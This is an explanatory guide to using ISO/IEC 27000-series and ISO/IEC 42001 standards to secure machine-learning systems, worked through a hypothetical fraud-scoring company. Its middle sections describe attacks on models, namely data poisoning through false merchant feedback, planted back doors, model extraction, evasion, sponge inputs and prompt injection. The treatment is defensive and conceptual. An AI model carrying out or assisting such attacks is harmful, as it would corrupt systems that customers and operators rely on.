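# Using the ISO/IEC 27000 information security standards to secure machine-learning systems

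## The ISO/IEC 27000 standards and the parts of a machine-learning system

The ISO/IEC 27000 standards are a family of international standards on managing information security, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They apply to organisations of any type and size, and cover how an organisation finds out what could go wrong with its information, decides what to do about it, gives someone the job and checks the result. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), numbered ISO/IEC 27000:2026, is a short overview and the entry point to the family.

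Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write out rules. The result is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. An organisation can restrict access to weights, training data and logs and back them up, as it would with any other files. But the standards are less well suited to attacks on a model that don't require access to its files.

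### Information security, risk and control

Information security means preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a dentist keeps the records of 2,000 patients on one laptop, confidentiality fails when a cleaner reads them. Integrity fails when an allergy is missing from a record and the dentist therefore prescribes the wrong antibiotic. Availability fails when the laptop stops working while patients are waiting.

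The final draft of the overview, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in April 2026, formally defines the three terms. Its clauses match those of the published edition. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person, entity or process gets the information. Availability means that an authorised entity can reach and use the information on demand. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness".

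Accuracy and completeness cover more than what people usually mean by integrity in practice, which is that information has not been changed without authorisation. Many security controls work on that narrower meaning. If a patient forgets his penicillin allergy and the receptionist types in exactly what he told her, nobody has tampered with the record, but it is still incomplete. Machine-learning systems take in a great deal of information in this way, from people who are authorised to supply it.

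The draft defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and explains it in the running text as the combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences are. A control is a rule, process or technical device that changes a risk. Locking the dentist's laptop in a cupboard overnight makes theft less likely. A nightly backup doesn't change the likelihood of theft, but it limits the loss to a day's entries instead of ten years of them. Encrypting the disk stops the thief from reading the records but doesn't help the dentist recover them.

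ISO/IEC calls changing risks in this way risk treatment, and ideally it continues until the organisation finds the risk acceptable. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is the residual risk. The method doesn't require the dentist to reduce a risk to zero, so she may well decide to accept losing one day's entries and add no further controls.

Such measures stop working if nobody maintains them: the backup disk fills up, a new receptionist inherits the old password, or a second surgery opens with a laptop that nobody thought about. An information security management system (ISMS) addresses this through the policies, roles, processes and checks by which an organisation manages its information security risks. It is not software. The dental practice's ISMS might fit on four pages that set out who decides about backups, who tries to restore one each month, and when the dentist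 reviews the risks. The draft covers the need for such reviews in a separate clause, "Constantly changing risks". Changes inside the organisation, or in what attackers want and are able to do, can alter both the likelihood and the consequence of a risk. The clause is more important for a company that replaces its main model every week than for a dental practice.

### What ISO/IEC 27000:2026 contains

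The number 27000 refers to both the family of standards and its first document, which causes some confusion. The catalogue page (ISO/IEC, 2026) lists the document as eleven pages long, published in July 2026 and priced at 67 Swiss francs. It is the sixth edition, and it contains no requirements for an organisation to comply with.

The first three clauses briefly cover scope, references and terms. Clause 4 explains why organisations need information security, what information is, how risks change, what a risk treatment plan is, and what an ISMS is for and how far it extends. Four principles follow, on setting up and improving an ISMS, introducing it successfully, determining what security the organisation needs, and integrating the work into its business processes. Clause 5 describes 18 related documents, grouped by function, and ends with the relationships between them.

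The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 drops most of the definitions in the 2018 edition. The 2018 title ended in "Overview and vocabulary", and that edition supplied the terms in common use across the family (ISO/IEC, 2018). The 2026 title ends in "Overview", and ISO/IEC states in the foreword that the text "is no longer a terminology document". IsecT, a specialist firm, counts 65 definitions removed and 12 left in its brief and rather critical review, *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026). Seven of the 12 come from other standards: four from ISO/IEC 27005, one from ISO/IEC 27002 and two from ISO/IEC 17000, which deals with conformity assessment.

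Older guides refer readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for definitions, but for most terms that advice no longer works. For example, the draft of July 2025 still defined "risk owner", the person who is accountable for a given risk and has the authority to accept or treat it. The final draft of March 2026 does not, although the role is basic to any ISMS. An organisation that writes its own security policy now does well to note which standard each of its terms comes from.

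IsecT finds clause 4 the most useful part and considers the treatment of the related documents a missed opportunity, because each of the 18 gets one sentence, and the table and diagram classify them without describing how they depend on one another. It also notes that the 2018 edition had 34 pages and was free. The complaint about the diagram has some merit, since the document's declared purpose is to explain relationships.

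None of the 18 documents in the overview is about artificial intelligence (AI), although telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities each have an entry. This is weak evidence that the series neglects AI, because by IsecT's estimate the overview covers only about a fifth of the roughly 100 standards with numbers in the 27000s. ISO/IEC (2026) also published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, in October, three months after the overview. Without an AI document, the overview applies to machine learning only through the general method. Under that method, a set of weights is information of value to the organisation, which considers the likelihood and consequences of what could happen to the weights and chooses controls accordingly.

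### A map of the family

In the ISO/IEC 27000 family, requirements standards set out what an organisation must do, and guidance standards give advice. An organisation can be certified only against a requirements standard. The functions below follow the short descriptions in SIST's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the Slovenian standards body's page on the draft overview. The edition dates are those that EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists as current.

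| Function | Standard | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for an ISMS | ISO/IEC 27001:2022, with an amendment of 2024 | Requirements |
| Information security controls | ISO/IEC 27002:2022 | Guidance |
| Managing information security risks | ISO/IEC 27005:2022 | Guidance |
| Setting up an ISMS | ISO/IEC 27003:2017 | Guidance |
| Monitoring, measurement and evaluation | ISO/IEC 27004 | Guidance |
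| Governance of information security | ISO/IEC 27014 | Guidance |
| Auditing an ISMS | ISO/IEC 27007 | Guidance |
| Rules for the bodies that audit and certify | ISO/IEC 27006-1 | Requirements for those bodies |

ISO/IEC 27001 contains the requirements, and most of the other documents help an organisation to meet them. Its Annex A is a reference list of 93 controls, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to put them into practice. ISO/IEC 27005 covers finding and weighing risks, which an organisation has to do before it can choose controls sensibly. ISO/IEC 27014 covers how an organisation's governing body directs, oversees and answers for information security. The rest of the 18 documents cover topics such as particular sectors, the economics of security and the competence of ISMS professionals.

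Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, as the American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* explains, but not to ISO/IEC 27000, which is an introduction to the series. Suppliers sometimes advertise an "ISO 27000 certification". They probably mean ISO/IEC 27001, and a customer can check by asking to see the certificate. The certificate covers how an organisation manages security and is not a test result for any model it sells.

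### The parts of a machine-learning system

A hypothetical payments company sells fraud scores to 5,000 customers. Customers send the details of a card payment through an interface and get back a number that indicates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The number comes from a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, here "fraud" and "legitimate".

Building the classifier starts with data collection. Merchants report back on earlier payments, and the company uses 200,000 of these feedback records for each training run. Each record also needs a label, the correct answer the model learns from. The label is largely the merchant's own report of whether the payment was fraudulent, so people outside the company decide what the model learns to treat as fraud.

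In training, a program goes through the labelled records and adjusts the weights step by step until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Engineers then deploy the model by loading the weights onto servers and connecting them to the interface, through which customers send queries and receive scores. A week later, the company retrains the classifier with new feedback, some of it about payments that the previous version let through, so each version affects the training data for the next.

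The company also runs a support assistant, built on a language model that it downloaded from the internet. A language model is a model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The company's engineers fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training for a while on a smaller collection of the company's own support conversations. People the company has never met did most of the collecting, labelling and training for the assistant, and the company received a finished set of weights.

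### Where machine learning differs from ordinary software

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, start from the position that AI is essentially software, and that measures for securing software also apply to it if someone explains how. They give the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker places or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Software quality standards already contain measures against data manipulation, and these help to some extent against poisoning, which is one form of it. Readers from machine learning may not recognise the connection because the standards do not use the word "poisoning".

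This is right for much of the payments company. The server that stores the model's weights needs access rules, updates and backups, just as the payroll server does. But Bezombes and colleagues add that the argument has limits, and several of them arise because a model learns its behaviour from data.

In an ordinary fraud filter, a programmer might write a rule that blocks any payment above 5,000 euros from a card less than a day old, and a colleague can read, question and test that rule. The classifier has no such rule, because what it has learned about new cards is spread across its weights. Someone can change its behaviour without access to the program by changing the training examples. Checking the examples by hand is impractical, because one person spending ten seconds per record would need about 556 hours, or nearly fourteen working weeks, to check 200,000 records, and the company trains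 the classifier every week.

Bezombes and colleagues note that a machine-learning system cannot reach 100 per cent in both precision and recall and has to trade one against the other. For the fraud classifier, precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all fraudulent payments that it flags. Unlike a wrong payslip, which points to a fault that somebody can find, a wrong fraud score may be a sign of an attack or just one of the errors that the company expects every day. Users who know the normal values can watch for departures from them, though Bezombes and colleagues expect this check to work better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones. Testing beforehand also helps less than usual, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all and a small change in an input can lead to a large change in the output.

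Bezombes and colleagues describe continuous learning, in which a system retrains on the data it receives in operation, as an easy target for poisoning because checking data quality in real time is very hard. They also concede that nobody has settled how often a system must retrain for its learning to count as continuous, so the payments company's weekly retraining may or may not count. The weekly schedule does give the company a few days to examine new feedback before the model learns from it, which it would not have if the model learned from each payment as it came in.

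The difference with the widest consequences for the standards is that someone can attack the system through permitted use. A fraudster with a merchant account can use the feedback that merchants are allowed to submit to report stolen-card payments as legitimate. A customer, who is allowed to send queries, can send a very large number of them and use the answers to build an imitation of the classifier. An access control checks whether an account is allowed to perform an action, so it would correctly allow both.

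Ordinary software can have the same problem, since a web form can carry a malicious command to the database behind it. But the developer can repair the program so that it treats whatever arrives through the form as plain text, and the form works as well as before. The classifier, however, is meant to learn from feedback and answer queries. The company can limit and monitor both activities, but each limit reduces the model's usefulness.

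### Attacks on machine learning by security goal

Bezombes and colleagues sort attacks on AI systems by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is security in the narrow sense, the protection of assets against attack. They distinguish it from a broader sense that includes data quality, human oversight and robustness, but consider the two hard to separate in practice.

Under confidentiality they put two entries:

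- In an oracle attack, someone sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, in order to rebuild the model (model extraction) or to learn something about its training data.
- In model disclosure, the weights themselves leak, through human error or through a third party with poor security.

Model theft covers both model extraction and weight theft, the copying of the stored weights. Encrypting the weight file protects against weight theft but not model extraction.

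Two more entries come under integrity:

- In evasion, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, for instance a low fraud score for a fraudulent payment.
- In poisoning, the attacker alters training data or the model itself, either to spoil the results in general or to plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that only the attacker knows how to set off.

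Under availability there is a single entry, denial of service:

- The attacker sends input in a format that the model cannot handle, or a "sponge example", an input built to make the model compute for as long as possible, and other users get no answer.

The entries are examples, sorted by the security goal they compromise, but a real attack may compromise one goal and then another. Bezombes and colleagues describe oracle attacks as possible preparation for evasion or poisoning. At the payments company, a fraudster with a customer account could first send queries to learn what the classifier reacts to, then design a fraudulent payment that it fails to detect. An organisation that assigns each attack to one goal and one team may notice only part of such a sequence.

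The table also dates from March 2023 and does not include prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. This is an obvious concern for the support assistant. Prompt injection fits the scheme fairly easily. If the assistant does something its owner did not intend, that is a failure of integrity, and if it then reveals one customer's details to another, that is also a failure of confidentiality.

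Attacks that are not specific to AI also matter, and the authors warn that they could harm the same three goals even more severely. An intruder with a stolen administrator password at the payments company can copy the weights, alter the feedback records and switch off the interface in one evening, without knowing anything about machine learning.

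## Assigning responsibility, setting the scope and listing the assets

Before the payments company can assess the risks to its fraud classifier, it must decide who makes decisions about the classifier's security and which parts of the business those decisions cover, and identify the assets to protect. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for all three. ISO/IEC 27014:2020, which covers the governance of information security, adds guidance for an organisation's leaders.

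### What the board decides

ISO/IEC 27014 separates governance from management. The governing body, usually the board, is accountable for the performance and conformance of the whole entity. It sets strategy and policy, evaluates the plans that managers propose and monitors the results. Top management directs the part of the entity that runs the ISMS and reports to the governing body. In a small company, the same people may do both jobs.

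ISO/IEC lists six objectives for governance. The table gives them in the standard's wording, with the corresponding clauses of ISO/IEC 27001. The questions are examples for the payments company.

| Objective | Clauses of ISO/IEC 27001 | A question for the payments company's board |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish integrated comprehensive entity-wide information security | 4.1, 4.3, 5 | Does somebody answer for the training data as well as for the servers? |
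| 2. Make decisions using a risk-based approach | 6 | How much extra fraud may a faulty model let through before we go back to last week's version? |
| 3. Set the direction of acquisition | 4.1, 5 | Who assessed the language model before the engineers downloaded it? |
| 4. Ensure conformance with internal and external requirements | 4.1, 4.2, 8, 10 | What do our contracts and the law require for merchant feedback, and who checks independently? |
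| 5. Foster a security-positive culture | 7 | Can a data scientist hold up a release over odd-looking data without getting into trouble? |
| 6. Ensure the security performance meets current and future requirements of the entity | 8, 9 | Will our checks still work if we retrain every day instead of every week? |

The word "acquisition" in the title of objective 3 can be misread. On ISO27001security's commentary page *ISO/IEC 27014*, IsecT takes it to mean corporate mergers and takeovers, not purchases of goods and services. The English draft put to a vote in January 2020, catalogued as ISO/IEC's *Sécurité de l'information, cybersécurité et protection de la vie privée* (2020), supports a wider reading. Its text on objective 3 covers investments, purchases, mergers, new technology, outsourcing and supplier contracts, and advises organisations to assess the security risk when they undertake any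 of them. The wider reading is more useful to a company that works with models. The language model behind the support assistant was free, so no purchasing department ever saw it, and without a rule from the board an engineer could have decided alone to use it.

A board pursues the objectives through four processes: evaluate, direct, monitor and communicate. Some guides still list a fifth, "assure", from the 2013 edition. ISMS.online's *ISO/IEC 27014 Information Security Governance*, a vendor's page, gives five processes in one paragraph and four in another.

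When the head of data science at the payments company proposes daily retraining, the board evaluates how that would affect the time available for checking feedback. It directs by setting a policy and a limit on risk. It monitors through the reports it requires, and it communicates with customers, regulators and staff.

The limit on risk should be a number that people can work with. The ISO/IEC draft bases the acceptable level of security on the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take, and mentions lost competitive advantage, liability, disruption, reputational harm and financial loss. Suppose the board accepts at most 100,000 euros of additional fraud from any one faulty version of the classifier. If a bad version lets through an extra 20,000 euros a day, the company has five days to notice and switch back. A fault found only at the next weekly release would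 cost 140,000 euros, so the company could not rely on the weekly cycle to catch mistakes. The board may want a much lower tolerance for theft of the weights, since a rival with the file could start selling the same scores at once.

ISO/IEC describes governance as giving assurance that people will follow the directives and that the governing body will receive "reliable and relevant reporting". For the classifier, an average accuracy figure is reliable but not very relevant, because an attack that benefits a handful of merchants barely changes it. The board learns more from a list of the releases that went out despite a failed check and who approved each one. It could also ask which data sources have no owner, and how long it took to switch back to an older version in the last practice run.

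The board also has to decide who may stop a release. Weekly retraining produces 52 releases a year, and eight or nine would go live between meetings of a board that meets six times a year. The board can't approve each one, so it has to delegate the power to stop them. Governance under ISO/IEC 27014 includes avoiding conflicts of interest in managing information security, which is a good reason not to leave this power solely with a head of data science whose bonus depends on shipping models. The board might let the security manager and the head of fraud operations each stop a release alone, and allow only the managing director to overrule them, in writing. Stopping a release causes little disruption because last week's version stays in service, but that version was not trained on the newest kinds of fraud.

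Another thread is preventing the organisation's information technology from being used to harm other organisations. This applies here because 5,000 customers act on the company's scores, and a manipulated classifier would do most of its damage in their accounts.

Organisations have to work out the details of these arrangements themselves. ISO27001security points out that the standard does not go into depth on reporting lines, divisions of responsibility or delegated authority, probably because organisations differ so much. The International Telecommunication Union publishes the same text free of charge as Recommendation X.1054. The 2020 edition has had the status "to be revised" since March 2026, and the third edition has reached the final draft stage.

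### Giving the training data an owner

The board's decisions have no effect until particular people are assigned to carry them out. Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 27001 makes top management responsible for assigning them. According to ISO/IEC's summary of the clause, top management sets policy and objectives, provides resources, assigns the roles for managing and reporting on information security, and supports other managers in their own areas.

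Three controls in Annex A add detail. Under control 5.2, the organisation defines and allocates security roles and responsibilities. This control is separate from clause 5.2 in the body of the standard, which covers the security policy. Control 5.3 separates conflicting duties so that, for example, the engineer who trains a model isn't the only person who approves it. Under control 5.4, managers require everyone who works for them to follow the security policy.

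An asset owner is responsible for an asset from the day it arrives until it is deleted. A risk to that asset can have a different owner. At the payments company, the head of data science may own the classifier's weights, while the head of the fraud-detection business owns the risk that a poisoned classifier lets fraud through. That person has the budget for more checks and would have to explain the losses to customers.

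A company that assigns ownership by department can easily leave its training data without an owner. The data scientists own the model because they built it, and the security team owns the servers because it patches them. The training data comes from outside and passes through both departments, and each assumes that the other looks after it.

Suppose 40 new merchant accounts together submit 3,000 feedback records in one week, all reporting stolen-card payments as legitimate. They make up 1.5 per cent of the 200,000 records for the next training run. The security team sees valid logins on well-maintained servers. The data scientists see a file with the expected number of rows and, after training, a model whose overall accuracy has hardly changed. A clerk in merchant services finds the accounts odd and opens a ticket. Security forwards it to data science because it concerns data, and data science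 sends it back because it concerns accounts. Every department has done its own job properly, but the classifier still trains on the records on Monday.

Someone who looks for a gap in responsibility can usually find it before an attack. A manager can ask three colleagues who may remove a suspicious merchant's records from the next training run, and check whether their answers agree. Other signs are that nobody has reviewed the list of people with write access to the feedback store since the store was set up, or that the data scientists learn only from the results that the definition of "fraud" used in the labels has changed.

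The company can fix this by naming one owner for the training data, with the power to approve new sources, decide who may change records and hold back a batch. The head of fraud operations is a better candidate than either technical department because the owner must know what a normal merchant looks like. An owner who can't read the data, or has no staff to examine it, will sign off every batch, leaving the company worse off than before because it believes that somebody is checking. The duty in clause 5 to provide resources therefore matters as much as the duty to assign roles.

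### Running ISO/IEC 42001 alongside ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. Organisations can be certified to it, as they can to ISO/IEC 27001. The payments company could run its AI and information security management systems together or separately.

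*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share ISO's common structure for clauses 4 to 10, which runs from the organisation's context and leadership through planning and operation to evaluation and improvement. A company that has already identified its interested parties, trained its internal auditors and scheduled a management review can therefore use the same arrangements for both standards. However, ISO/IEC 42001 has a separate list of controls in its own Annex A, with 38 controls under nine objectives.

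An ISMS protects information, whereas an AI management system covers an organisation's whole conduct of AI, including its effects on people outside. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess the impact of any system that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. If a competitor copies the classifier's weights, the problem falls under ISO/IEC 27001, while poisoned labels fall under both standards. If the classifier blocks legitimate payments from one district twice as often as from others, even though nobody has tampered with the data or the weights, the problem falls under ISO/IEC 42001 and may never appear in a register of security risks.

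The main practical argument for running the standards together is that it avoids duplication. Dhiman describes organisations whose security, risk and legal teams each pursue their own AI framework and end up with separate inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. Dhiman is a single practitioner working from documents, and acknowledges that no long-term field study has tested the proposed way of unifying the frameworks, but the description of duplicated work is plausible.

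Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, recommends starting from the ISMS. The organisation first identifies which existing security controls already cover an AI risk, then which need a supplement, and finally which risks need a new control. Pötsch expects that the organisation can then add the AI management system with "minimal effort", but the paper gives no figures on effort to support this.

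Another argument for a joint system is that the two standards can conflict. A cardholder whose payment fails has a good claim to an explanation, and the people responsible for AI will want to give one. The security team will object that detailed explanations help fraudsters learn what the classifier reacts to. In a joint system, the disagreement goes to one meeting where somebody has the authority to settle it, whereas with two systems each team may follow its own policy without noticing the other's.

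However, Pötsch notes that the ISO standards do not clearly define where an ISMS ends and an AI management system begins, and that AI governance includes transparency questions outside a chief information security officer's role. The family's overview lists a guide to combining ISO/IEC 27001 with ISO/IEC 20000-1, the standard for managing IT services, but none for combining it with ISO/IEC 42001. A company that combines the two systems has to decide for itself where the boundary lies, and a security manager who also has to handle fairness complaints may neglect server security.

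For a company with one classifier and one assistant, duplicated paperwork seems the greater danger. The company can keep a single inventory, audit programme and management review while giving security and responsible AI separate leads, each with their own criteria for acceptable risk. The two standards together may still leave a gap in data quality, and Bezombes and colleagues mention ISO 9001, the quality management standard, as a possible complement.

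### Setting the scope

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to define the boundaries of its ISMS. The organisation has to consider the issues that affect it, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and the interfaces and dependencies between what is inside the boundaries and what is outside. ISO/IEC 27014 distinguishes three types of ISMS, which cover a whole entity (type A), part of one (type B) or parts of several (type C).

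Suppose the payments company chooses a type B scope and describes it as "the production platform". This takes in the interface through which customers send queries, the servers that calculate scores and the weights on those servers. The boundary is tidy, and the platform is what customers pay for. It leaves out most of the places where somebody could change the classifier or copy it:

- Data labelling stays outside, so nobody working under the ISMS has to ask who can alter a label.
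- The research cluster, the group of machines on which the data scientists run experiments and train models, also stays outside. If each weekly run saves ten intermediate copies of the weights there, the cluster collects 520 copies in a year, while the security team carefully encrypts the one in production.
- Notebooks are documents in which data scientists write and run code step by step. They often contain extracts of real data, and a data scientist can e-mail one to a colleague as easily as any other document.
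- External annotators, people at another firm who label support conversations for the assistant, receive customers' words on computers that the company doesn't control.

A type B scope also limits authority. When an ISMS covers only part of an entity, ISO/IEC defines "top management" as the people who direct that part. The head of the production platform can order changes on the scoring servers, but not on the research cluster, which has a different head. If a stolen laptop in research puts the weights at risk, the matter has to go to the board, which remains accountable for the whole company regardless of what the ISMS covers.

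There is a reasonable case for the narrow scope, but it excludes the training data, where checks for poisoning are most useful. The narrow scope is quicker to set up, and researchers who have to request permission for every experiment will work more slowly or find a way round the rules. The company must still consider training, because clause 4.3 covers dependencies and the platform depends on a new file of weights every week. A careful company would treat its research department like an outside supplier and check each file before accepting it. However, this check works poorly for weights, because the platform team can't reliably tell from them whether a model has been poisoned.

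The wider scope also need not be very burdensome. The draft of ISO/IEC 27014 states that comprehensive security does not require a single set of measures across the entity, so the company can apply strict rules to the production servers and lighter ones to experiments on artificial data. The draft also extends responsibility to information that external parties store or transfer. The company can include in its ISMS choosing what to send the annotators' firm, agreeing terms with it and checking what it returns, although it cannot simply place the firm itself inside the ISMS. The supplier controls cover the terms themselves.

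A scope statement for the company might read: "The collection and labelling of merchant feedback and support conversations, and the training, evaluation, storage and operation of the fraud classifier and the support assistant, including the research cluster, notebooks and exchanges with external annotators." A certificate covers only what is within the scope, so although this statement is longer than "the production platform", it lets a customer who reads it on the certificate see that the company is managing the security of the training data.

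### The asset inventory

The scope defines which activities the ISMS covers but doesn't list the assets to protect within them. Bezombes and colleagues note that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 is at the level of the organisation, while choosing suitable measures depends on an analysis of the particular system. The company starts that analysis with the asset inventory.

Under control 5.9, an organisation keeps an inventory of its information and other associated assets, with their owners. Under control 5.12, it classifies information according to its needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to the requirements of interested parties. The payments company uses three classes: internal, confidential and restricted. Only a short list of named people may access restricted information.

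Several of the assets are specific to machine learning. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves partway through a run, so that the run can resume from there after a crash. An evaluation set consists of labelled records that the company keeps out of training and uses to test the finished model. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a language model receives before each user's text, such as "answer only questions about payments".

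| Asset | Owner | Classification | Security goal that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw merchant feedback | Head of fraud operations | Confidential | Integrity, because the classifier learns from it |
| Labels | Head of fraud operations | Internal | Integrity, because a changed label changes what the model treats as fraud |
| Classifier weights | Head of data science | Restricted | Confidentiality, because anyone with the file can run the model |
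| Assistant weights | Head of customer support | Confidential | Integrity, because an altered copy would answer every customer |
| Checkpoints | Head of data science | Restricted | Confidentiality, because a late checkpoint is almost as good as the final weights |
| Evaluation sets | Risk manager | Restricted | Integrity, because the decision to release depends on them |
| System prompts | Head of customer support | Internal | Integrity, because they steer the assistant |
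| Query logs | Head of platform operations | Confidential | Confidentiality, because they contain payment details |

Control 5.12 includes integrity as a basis for classifying information, and the company needs to apply it to the training labels because a fraudster can gain more by altering them than by reading them. Many companies classify information only by how secret it is. The labels would then get little attention, since a list of "fraud" and "legitimate" is useless to a thief without the records it belongs to. To protect their integrity, the company could, for instance, mark the labels "internal, integrity critical" and require a second person to approve bulk changes.

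Checkpoints are easy to forget because nobody sells them or shows them to customers. They should have the same classification as the final weights. They should also have an expiry date, because deleting most of the 520 copies is simpler than protecting them all.

The evaluation sets belong to the risk manager because of control 5.3. If the data scientists could edit the records used to decide whether their model passes, mistakes or wishful thinking would be hard to detect. The sets are also restricted because an evaluation record that gets into the training data makes the model look better than it is.

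The last column gives only the security goal that the owner should protect first for each asset when time and money are short. The risk assessment has to consider the other goals as well. For example, the classifier's weights also need integrity, because an intruder could replace them with a version that contains a back door. The query logs need it too, because they may be the only evidence that somebody has been copying the model through its answers.

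### Lineage: which data produced which model

The inventory has one row for the classifier's weights, but a year of weekly retraining has produced 52 versions, each trained on a different dataset. Lineage is the record of which data, code and earlier models went into each version.

To keep this record, the company stores an unchanging copy of the training data before each run and computes a fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one entry. It then writes down that fingerprint, the version of the training program, the settings, the evaluation results, the name of the person who approved the release and the fingerprint of the resulting weights. A program can do nearly all of this, and the record takes up very little space. The stored data takes up more and contains payment details that the company may have to delete after a time, so the privacy and security teams need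 to agree on how long to keep it.

Suppose the 40 false merchant accounts begin sending reports in week 22, and the company discovers them in week 30, after that week's training run. With lineage, the company can look up every run that used their records and find the nine affected versions, instead of having to guess when the trouble began. It can put the version from week 21 back into service that day, remove the false reports and train again.

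Tracing the data is not always enough. If each run starts from the previous week's weights, the false reports continue to influence later versions that were not trained on them, so the record has to show which weights each run started from. False reports can also influence later versions indirectly, because each version affects the feedback that trains the next. A feedback record should therefore note which version scored the payment.

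In March 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that standards did not fully address the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. Quality standards such as ISO 9001 covered the traceability of processes. But data comes from many sources and changes along the way, and developers build on third-party components. They described the problem of tracing such data and components as "largely unaddressed", although it is relevant to most threats.

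Coverage of data provenance has improved somewhat since then. ISO/IEC 42001, then still a draft, includes a control under which an organisation defines and documents a process for recording where its data comes from. The first parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, also unfinished then, came out in 2024. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 still has no control that names data lineage, although its controls on asset inventory and change management come close. In 2024, Pötsch proposed AI modules for a German security framework and listed documenting the provenance and use of data among the additions the framework needed.

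ISO/IEC 42001, which an organisation can be certified against, now includes a requirement to record the origin of data. This is one more reason for the payments company to run it alongside its ISMS. The control leaves the form of the record to the organisation, so a spreadsheet entry of "merchant feedback, updated weekly" might count, but it would not have helped anyone find the nine affected versions.

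The company's record of the support assistant can begin only with the download of the language model. The company can note the source, date, version and fingerprint of the file, and the support conversations it used for fine-tuning. It depends on what the supplier chose to publish for information about the model's earlier training data.

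## Assessing the risks to a machine-learning system

Once the payments company knows which assets it has and who owns them, it can work out what might go wrong with them and how much that would matter. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to define and apply a process for assessing information security risks. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on how to do this, and its fourth edition (October 2022) follows the layout of ISO/IEC 27001.

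### What clause 6.1.2 requires

The organisation sets its risk criteria, including those for accepting risks and carrying out assessments, before it looks at any particular risk. The payments company might decide that a risk owner may accept an expected loss of up to 250,000 euros a year, and that every estimate must be a range in euros covering one year. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for anyone to raise it later to make an inconvenient risk acceptable.

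The process must also produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the organisation repeats it. If the head of data science rates the likelihood of poisoning as "low" in March and the security manager rates it as "high" in June, although nothing has changed, they may agree about the facts but mean different things by the words. The organisation should therefore write down what probability each word stands for.

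ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope of its ISMS. These risks include evasion if integrity means accuracy and completeness. A fraud score is information, so an attacker who causes a wrong score damages its integrity, even without changing the model's weights or any stored record.

The organisation also names an owner for each risk, a role that ISO/IEC 27005 still defines. At the payments company, the head of the fraud-detection business already owns the poisoning risk. The commercial director is a better owner for the model-extraction risk than the head of platform operations. Customers' queries pass through the platform operations department's servers, but limiting those queries reduces revenue, and only the commercial director can decide to do that.

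The analysis covers the potential consequences of each risk, its "realistic likelihood" and the resulting level of risk. ISO/IEC defines likelihood as the chance of something happening. An organisation may measure or judge it, and may express it in words, as a probability or as a frequency. The organisation can therefore use a reasoned estimate and doesn't need attack statistics to comply.

Finally, in the evaluation, the organisation compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. ISO/IEC describes the whole process as a loop. If the assessment doesn't provide enough information to decide what to do, the organisation repeats it, perhaps with a different scope or with an expert it hadn't consulted. It also has to keep documentation of the process.

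### Finding risks from assets and from events

The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 divided risk identification into identifying assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences. According to PECB, a training and certification company, the 2022 edition replaces this list with two approaches, one of which is asset-based. A company that still uses a template from before 2022 probably follows only the asset-based approach.

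In the asset-based approach, the company looks for the threats to each asset in its inventory and the weaknesses those threats could exploit. In the event-based approach, the company starts with risk sources, such as people who might want to harm it or profit from it, and works out what they could cause. ISO/IEC calls the result a risk scenario, a sequence of events leading from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence.

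The event-based approach is much more likely than the asset-based one to identify the risk of poisoning through merchant feedback. In an asset-based assessment, the row for raw merchant feedback would list threats such as theft, deletion and unauthorised changes, and weaknesses such as shared passwords and late software updates. These are worth addressing, but none covers a merchant who logs in with his own password and submits a false report.

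In an event-based assessment, the company might begin with a fraudster who has 1,000 stolen card numbers and wants the classifier to give his payments low scores. The classifier learns which payments to score low from merchants' reports, and the fraudster can open merchant accounts. From this, the assessors could identify the risk of the 40 false accounts within a few minutes, without having to find a technical fault.

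An assessor can find the same attack by starting from the inventory. ISO/IEC defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness of an asset or control, which is broad enough to include a label's dependence on what a merchant reports. But an assessor who works from a general catalogue of threats is unlikely to think of it.

The asset-based approach is more useful once the company knows the scenario. Drata, a compliance software vendor, describes it as following the attacker's path through connected assets, while Secureframe, another vendor, describes it as listing each asset's threats and vulnerabilities. Using Drata's version, the company would trace the false reports from the merchant account to the feedback store, the labels, the training run and the weights, and consider what would stop them at each point.

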